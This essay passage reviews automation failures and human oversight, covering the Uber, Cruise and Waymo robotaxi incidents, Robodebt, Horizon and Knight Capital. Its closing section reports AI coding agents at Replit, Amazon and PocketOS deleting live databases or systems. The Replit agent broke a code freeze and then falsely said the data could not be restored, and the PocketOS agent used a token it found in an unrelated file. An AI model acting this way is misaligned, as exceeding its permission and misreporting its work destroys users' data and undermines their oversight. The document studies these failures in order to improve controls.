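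The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Uber crash in Arizona was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the driving system. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively and lacking measures against their complacency, and it attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes it listed were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

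The legal consequences fell mainly on the operator. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash. Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in suits for damages, so the agency's criticism of Uber had no direct legal force.

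The operator had some control over the outcome, although the case resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. It concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The difficulty of watching a machine for a long time does not fully explain her inattention, because the streaming began before the car reached a public road.

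However, that calculation covers what an attentive person could have done in those few seconds, not whether Uber could expect its operators to stay attentive shift after shift. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the US Senate, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) said that drivers monitor automation poorly and often disengage from the task. The operator had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. She deserved part of the blame, but the phone violations that Uber had already found made such a lapse foreseeable. Only Uber could have restored the second operator, checked the footage or turned on Volvo's automatic braking. The crumple zone idea therefore fits the distribution of criminal penalties better than it fits her control over the car.

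Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later. When Uber resumed testing that December, it had reversed most of the choices that mattered in the Tempe crash. Each car carried two people, a camera triggered a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and the software no longer suppressed braking. Uber also limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. These changes show that better controls were available within nine months, though they don't prove that the earlier design was negligent.

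Government oversight also had a gap. Sumwalt pointed out that the federal road safety agency regulates vehicles while the states regulate drivers, which works badly when a person and a computer share the driving. Arizona didn't require Uber to submit a safety plan before testing with someone in the car.

### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman at a crossing in central San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

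The software misclassified the crash as a side impact, according to Fortune (2024), and did not detect the woman under the car. It pulled over, which is normally sensible after a minor collision because a car stopped in traffic can cause another one. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes the pullover as an attempt to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe state. In STAMP's terms, the software had a wrong process model, so it chose a manoeuvre that was dangerous with a person under the car. Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop, and this one stopped sooner only because it detected interference with a tyre.

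Remote staff could see some of what was happening. One operator in Arizona later described seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another said the car was already pulling over. But the car could move without their permission. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian, or by keeping a safety driver on board. The first change would have caused little disruption, since collisions with pedestrians are rare and the car had already stopped.

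Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what happened next. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, shows how slowly the facts spread through the company. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled. Cruise's complete video was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but the system did not notify staff until 6:28. By then, an engineer had worked out from technical data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and had told colleagues at 3:45. More than 100 employees received this information before Cruise began briefing government officials that morning.

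At the first meetings, with the mayor's office, the federal road safety agency (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise's staff played or tried to play the complete video but did not mention the dragging. They planned to rely on the video and wait for questions, but internet problems probably stopped officials from seeing all of it clearly. While preparing for the NHTSA briefing, a Cruise lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Employees said they did discuss the dragging fully with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies.

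Cruise was less open with the press. Its communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior members of the team knew this was untrue. Leaders were preoccupied with correcting early stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. That correction was justified, but it left out what the car did after the impact.

Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked that day whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that there was too little evidence to justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case", which was reasonable as a claim about frequency because Cruise had driven more than five million miles without a previous pedestrian injury. But other Cruise cars were also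 unable to detect a person underneath them, so another such crash could have had the same result.

The DMV stopped the service by suspending Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It said it had learned of the dragging from another agency and that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. Cruise withdrew its cars from the road over the following weeks. The people at Cruise who had the best information could have stopped the service themselves but decided not to, which left the decision to a regulator that had received an incomplete account.

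Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The investigators reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors, but did not interview the regulators. They could not determine conclusively which video the DMV had seen. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel was working for both Cruise and GM, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions.

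Later legal action went further than the firm's conclusion. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had opened investigations by January 2024. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November, in an agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month. Unlike in Tempe, there was no operator in the car to blame, and the company itself paid the penalties, which were for its reporting and not for the design that let the car move.

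### Waymo, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout caused a surge in these requests, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

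Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when it was starting out. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but a single blackout could now make hundreds of cars send requests for help at about the same time. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

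In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) said that requests began to rise well above normal levels at about 5 pm. It suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking or recalling its cars. During the outage, its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo warned that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the problem with traffic lights. The total also counts stops rather than cars, although a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority referred to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

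*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the emergency services, identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the Saturday of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The agency said its figures were probably too low because staff dealing with the emergency had little time to record incidents.

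The two accounts differ about when the trouble began. Waymo said that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark traffic signals in the first few hours, but the city's dispatchers were calling its emergency hotline from about 3 pm. Their 31 calls took more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Some of the early calls may have been about other problems, but they were still a warning that Waymo's staff were not keeping up.

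Waymo had an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message. The mayor also contacted the company directly in December. In its public account, Waymo links the suspension to the city's request that residents stay off the streets, while in its filing it emphasises the surge in requests. It is therefore unclear how far the company stopped on its own initiative.

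Suspending the service did not clear the roads. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides. At least 63 cars needed someone to retrieve them, according to the SFCTA. Stopping is often safest for a single car that cannot proceed, but many cars stopping at once can block a city's emergency routes. To make the whole fleet safe, Waymo needed enough people to respond to the cars' requests for help and move any that stayed stuck.

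Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark a blackout area so that its cars send fewer of them. At a city hearing in March 2026, it apologised for the disruption but declined to say how many remote staff it had for each car. Without that number, outsiders cannot judge whether the changes would be enough in a larger emergency.

In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion into more of California. San Diego's public transport operator had objected, citing the blackout, but the commission's staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review. Their job was to check that Waymo's passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements, while the DMV is responsible for whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. The staff had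 asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions and accepted its answer, but the approval doesn't settle whether Waymo handled the blackout well.

### When a human is the last resort

| Control | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment design | Volvo's automatic braking was off during tests on public roads | The car pulled over after a collision it had misclassified | One blackout could make many cars need help at once |
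| Permissions | The software could not brake hard for one second | The car could move again without approval | Some cars had to wait for approval |
| Evidence quality | The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact | The car did not detect the woman; officials got an incomplete account | Waymo added an alert for surges in requests only afterwards |
| Staffing | One operator, whom supervisors rarely checked | Remote staff saw the crash but did not control the pullover | Staff could not keep up with requests or hotline calls |
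| Stop authority | The operator could take over but reacted too late | Executives kept the fleet running; the DMV suspended it after 22 days | Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge began |
| Consequences | The operator pleaded guilty; prosecutors did not charge Uber | Cruise paid penalties and lost its permit | Waymo faced public questioning, then won approval to expand |

Whether a driverless car should wait for a person to decide depends on what happens while it waits. Cruise's car should have waited. After it had hit someone and stopped, it could have stayed there while remote staff looked at the cameras. Waymo's cars waited too long at dark junctions, where each car caused more disruption with every minute and hundreds were subject to the same rule. In Tempe there was no time to wait, so a person could help only by already watching the road.

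A human last resort is therefore most useful when the system can wait without doing harm and requests for help do not all arrive together. The insurer's agent normally meets the first condition, because a doubtful claim can wait a day. It could fail the second after a storm, when thousands of customers submit unusual claims and the agent marks many of them as uncertain. A team large enough for an ordinary day would then have a backlog when customers most needed their money.

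## Official investigations of automated debts, accounts and trading

Some of the fullest records of automated systems going wrong concern software far simpler than a driverless car's. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, divided people's annual income by the number of fortnights in a year. Horizon was the British Post Office's accounting system. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones. In all three cases, the software followed rules that people had written and was not AI.

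The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) draws on more than 958,000 government documents, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) heard 298 witnesses over 226 days. Unlike a car's sensor data, these records show who received warnings and what they did next.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which made the payments, used a system called Robodebt to look for people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, the system treated them as having under-reported. The department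 then demanded money back unless the person could show that this was wrong.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing, correctly reports no income, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

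| | What happened | After averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fortnightly income, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Fortnightly income, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight, January to June | A$500 | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Debt with Robodebt's 10 per cent penalty | A$0 | A$6,435 |

Her annual total of A$26,000 is accurate, but it doesn't show when she earned the money, which her entitlement depends on. Averaging works for someone with steady pay all year, but the typical benefit claimant doesn't have that. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who gave expert evidence to the Royal Commission, had spotted the problem in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

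### The checks that Robodebt removed

For years the department had compared its records with the tax office's, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. According to the Royal Commission, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records.

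Robodebt first targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. Officers could not have reviewed that many by the old method, and the predicted savings depended on avoiding those reviews. The system sent each person a letter asking them to explain the income mismatch online. If they didn't, it averaged their income and raised a debt. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during this online phase.

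This moved the burden of proof onto people who often had no way to meet it. They had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had closed. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online, and it sent letters to addresses that were years out of date. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could have expected most of the debts to be based on averages.

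People who replied could fare just as badly. Some logged on and correctly confirmed the annual figure, without being warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. But this does not fully explain the harm, because in 2015 staff ran a manual version of the scheme that also relied on annual tax data when people did not respond. An employee who has only an average to work from will reach the same wrong answer as the software. The old compliance officers did better mainly because they got pay records from employers.

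### Five years of warnings

Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. Human Services ran it, while Social Services was in charge of the policy and the legislation behind it.

| Date | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers advised that averaging might conflict with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
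| December 2016 | Australia's main welfare charity body wrote to the minister about false debts | Human Services paused the online system in January 2017, then restarted it |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt | Human Services corrected those individual cases and continued to average other people's income |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, Clayton Utz, said in draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |
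| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for a debt that a woman was challenging in court | Human Services recalculated her debt in the hope of ending the case, but also sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages could not prove a debt without other evidence | In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone |

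The pause in January 2017 shows that the department could stop the system. The department used the time to improve how people experienced the scheme, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, but it did not get rid of averaging.

The scheme resumed after a favourable report from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies. Social Services had first given the Ombudsman new advice from an in-house lawyer, who wrote that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no law. The Royal Commission later found that the lawyer had been under pressure. When the Ombudsman asked for older advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and said the scheme had since changed to let people correct the data. This was untrue, because the plan had always allowed corrections. The outside check failed because the Ombudsman depended on evidence from the departments under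 investigation, and accepted that the scheme followed the law. For years afterwards, ministers cited the report against their critics.

The tribunal reached the right answer, but it could only decide one case at a time and did not publish decisions at that level. Terry Carney, a tribunal member who repeatedly ruled against Robodebt, said the department usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that the department never appealed against a ruling that a Robodebt was unenforceable. By not appealing, it avoided a more prominent defeat. Carney applied for another term that year and did not get one, but this doesn't establish that his rulings were the reason.

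### The departments' defence and the consequences

Officials said that averages were the best available evidence and that they used them only when people supplied nothing better. This defence has some merit, because an agency has to be able to act when people ignore its letters. But the department could legally demand pay records from employers. In one court case, according to the woman's submissions, which Victoria Legal Aid published, it did so only after she had sued.

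Another defence came from Kathryn Campbell, who had led Human Services. She said she knew in 2015 that averaging needed a change in the law but that the matter belonged to Social Services, according to The New Daily's *ATO passive in providing robodebt data* (2022). Officials also said the proposal had changed after the early legal advice. The Royal Commission answered that nobody closely involved could credibly have believed the proposal no longer used averaging or needed new law, since the number of planned reviews was the same and the expected savings were almost the same.

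In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Some may have owed money, because the refunds covered every debt that relied even partly on averaging. A class action brought them about A$112 million, and a court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

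Few individuals faced consequences. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the proposal's development and later became prime minister. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions from its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial.

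### How Horizon's accounts became proof of theft

Robodebt misused figures that were mostly accurate. In Horizon's case the figures themselves could be wrong.

Sub-postmasters run most British post offices as small businesses under contract to the government-owned Post Office. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, a computer system maintained by Fujitsu. It recorded each sale and cash delivery and calculated how much money a branch should have. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office generally demanded the difference, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself for theft, fraud or false accounting.

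A fault that came to light in 2015 shows how a branch could wrongly appear to be missing money. A sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash when the screen failed to clear, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, and the branch appeared to have lost £24,000.

Sub-postmasters had to submit accounts regularly to continue trading. Someone who couldn't explain a shortfall could pay it or sign accounts that showed the money as present. Signing exposed them to a charge of false accounting, even if no money had really been lost. Dillon puts the number of wrongful convictions at over 900 in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*.

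### Who knew about the faults

Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors. In 2010 Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a Horizon fault that had affected the accounts of about 60 branches. Notes of the meeting record a concern that news of the fault could affect court cases in which sub-postmasters were disputing Horizon's data. That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster who had blamed Horizon for her shortfall, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for the prosecution had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The Post Office brought few such prosecutions after that, but it did not disclose Clarke's advice to the people already convicted until 2020.

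The Post Office also kept defending Horizon in court. When more than 500 sub-postmasters sued it in the High Court, its expert argued that faults were too rare to explain their losses, given some three million monthly branch accounts. Mr Justice Fraser rejected this analysis in 2019. He found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that faults could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years.

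The expert's argument has a flaw that applies to any automated system that accuses people. A low overall error rate is a poor guide to how many of the accused are innocent. If only one account in 10,000 contained a false shortfall, three million accounts would still contain 300 of them. The Post Office also looked for branches with shortfalls rather than prosecuting at random, and those are where the faulty accounts would be.

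In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability but had failed to investigate them properly or disclose them to defendants. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of the final report in July 2025. It deals with the human impact and compensation, but Williams also concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the early system could make errors. The second part will set out "who knew what and when", according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *End of year newsletter* (2025). In July 2026 the inquiry was still listing only the first volume. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest and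 described even that as very unlikely. Police are waiting for the rest of the report before they recommend charges.

The Post Office no longer defends what it did. Its chair, Nigel Railton, said that many people had made harmful choices over two decades and that the organisation had not listened to postmasters (Post Office, 2025). By the time of the Post Office's later statement, *We apologise unreservedly*, compensation schemes had paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people.

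### What the law presumed about computers

A change in the law of England and Wales made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Since then, courts have presumed that it was, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working.

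Sub-postmasters struggled to get the evidence they needed. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that such evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. Fujitsu held the error logs, so sub-postmasters had to work from a receipt printer and a calculator. People with a Robodebt were in much the same position, because they had to disprove the organisation's figure with records that somebody else held.

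The presumption probably didn't decide these cases by itself. Under the old rule, the Post Office could have called a Fujitsu employee to say that Horizon was working, and in some trials it did so anyway. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence, and the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed in that duty. A stricter rule would help most if it forced the organisation to produce its error logs, rather than letting it rely on a witness who says the system works.

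Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It suggested that a new rule could cover accounting programs, fraud detection software and AI, but not text messages or breathalyser readings. It was concerned that a broad rule could slow the courts, because so many prosecutions, even for routine driving offences, now involve computer evidence. In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE supported an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). During the debate, a supporter of the amendment complained about the government's delay (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). According to Parallel Parliament, one member of the House of Lords called the presumption an "absurdity", and it was still in place after a further debate that March.

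### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 lasted less than an hour. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed on US exchanges. One of its programs divided large orders into small ones. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 100 shares each, and it had to keep count to stop at 1,000.

The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part that kept count and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, which reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight had no written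 procedure requiring a second person to check.

When the market opened at 9:30, orders with that setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which sent out small orders continuously. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had unintentionally sold another $3.15 billion. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million and nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

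Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails naming the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody had the job of acting on them.

Senior staff noticed the positions building up as soon as trading began, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The trades were going into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the program sending the orders. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

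The engineers then tried to fix the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, but that code was the only thing preventing those servers from running Power Peg, so all eight now had the problem. In STAMP's terms, the engineers had a wrong process model, because they acted as if the new code was at fault. They could have limited the damage without any diagnosis by disconnecting the program from the market, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that. It did have the technology, since one of its trading groups had a system that automatically shut down some of its strategies if they lost too much.

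Knight paid a $12 million penalty to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first case under its rule on access to the markets. The firm neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. Before the failure, its compliance staff had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule. The SEC objected that they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without asking what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it accidentally traded on test data. It fixed that fault but did not broadly consider whether another system might send wrong orders.

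### Who benefits when the system is wrong

Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, and everyone at the firm wanted the trading to stop. The firm needed an automatic limit, or someone with permission to disconnect the system before the cause was known. European trading rules now require a kill function for this purpose.

A faster switch would have made little difference to Robodebt or Horizon, because both organisations could already stop. Human Services had paused its system once, and the Post Office could have dropped a prosecution at any time. But the errors brought in money. False debts counted towards the savings that ministers had promised, and sub-postmasters who made good false shortfalls paid the Post Office. Stopping would also have meant admitting that earlier debts and convictions were unsafe, which became more expensive every year. Officials could expect to meet their targets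 if they carried on, but would have had to explain a budget gap or a wrongful imprisonment if they stopped.

Knight might have been saved if one person had been responsible for reading the warning emails. The lawyers' warnings about Robodebt did reach the people responsible, but those people had reasons not to act on them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended rules to make warnings harder to ignore. Within three months of receiving draft legal advice, a department should either have it finalised or record why not. Staff should also tell senior officials about tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues.

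The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney, the former tribunal member, argues that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons such schemes arise. That seems right about the incentives, since a department that has promised savings will still be reluctant to learn that they are not real.

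The insurer with the claims agent could fail in either way. An automatic cap on daily payments would prevent most of the losses if the agent started paying every claim twice, but it wouldn't stop wrong refusals, which save the insurer money. To catch those, the insurer would need to send every refusal that an ombudsman overturns to someone who isn't judged on payouts. That person would have to look for other customers with the same problem, and be able to suspend automatic refusals during the search.

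## Incidents in which AI agents destroyed data or broke services

Knight Capital's program did only what programmers had written, even if they had forgotten it, whereas an AI agent works out its own steps towards a goal and may take one that nobody asked for. In three cases between July 2025 and April 2026, agents doing ordinary software work reportedly deleted live data or a live system. No attacker was involved, and each agent had enough access for a bad decision to cause the loss.

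### How an agent gets the power to act

A language model produces only text. The software around it turns some of that text into commands and sends them to other systems, such as a database. The database carries out a command if it arrives with a valid credential, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that programs use in place of a password), without checking whether the command is a good idea. What an agent can do therefore depends on which credentials it can use.

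An agent often inherits the role of the person using it, so an agent working in an engineer's session can do whatever the engineer can. This requires no setup, but the role covers everything the engineer might need to do in a year, while the agent may need only a small part of that access for one afternoon. The logs may also record both the engineer's and the agent's actions under the engineer's name.

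Alternatively, the organisation can give the agent its own account with its own permissions, as the insurer does for its claims agent. Staff can limit such an account, follow its activity and cancel it without locking anybody out. But someone has to decide what the account may do, and will be tempted to add a permission whenever a task fails for lack of one.

An agent can also find a credential that somebody left in a file. Nobody decided to grant this access, so it won't appear on any list of what the agent may do. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) mention that an agent could also create an account for itself. They recommend that developers record how an agent gained access to each tool.

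### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app for it with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. By SaaStr's count, he warned it eleven times in capital letters.

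The agent had direct access to the live database because Replit apps then used one database for both development and real customer data. SaaStr admits it never imagined that the two shared a database. After some of its queries returned no data, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The deletion was not precisely timed, but a message from the agent, quoted in Fortune (2025), described the destruction as taking "seconds".

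The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July reporting that Replit's rollback function had worked. SaaStr says that the agent lacked access to Replit's documentation about backups, and that its false answer nearly prevented the recovery. On 20 July Lemkin tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

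Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV, and announced separate databases for development and live use. Replit's documentation now says the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes an update, but Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. A smaller risk remains if the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm the renaming when asked, because the update then drops the data in that column.

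### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The Financial Times first reported that an AI coding agent had interrupted a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in mid-December 2025 (Rosner-Uddin, 2026). Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that AWS engineers had let the agent, Amazon's own Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Kiro determined that it should "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

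The newspaper's sources described at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, they described an agent with an operator's permissions and no compulsory second approval. One source said that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the same source called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

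Amazon disputes much of this. It blames user error, in the form of a misconfigured role, and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer enquired about it. It calls the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default but the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

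Amazon and the newspaper's sources both describe excessive access. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which fits the sources' claim that no such rule applied before. The two sides disagree about the second outage and about whether the agent's autonomy mattered. Neither side is neutral, since Amazon has a product to protect and the sources are anonymous. Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the sources.

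### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder described the incident of 24 April 2026 in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). An agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

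The agent hit a problem with mismatched credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It looked for a token that would let it do this, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command. Nine seconds later, the live database on that volume was gone, apparently along with its backups. The newest copy PocketOS had elsewhere was three months old. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

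More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. On Sunday he announced that the data was back. Both he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes once they made contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The technical means of recovery had apparently existed all weekend, so most of the delay came from reaching someone who could use them.

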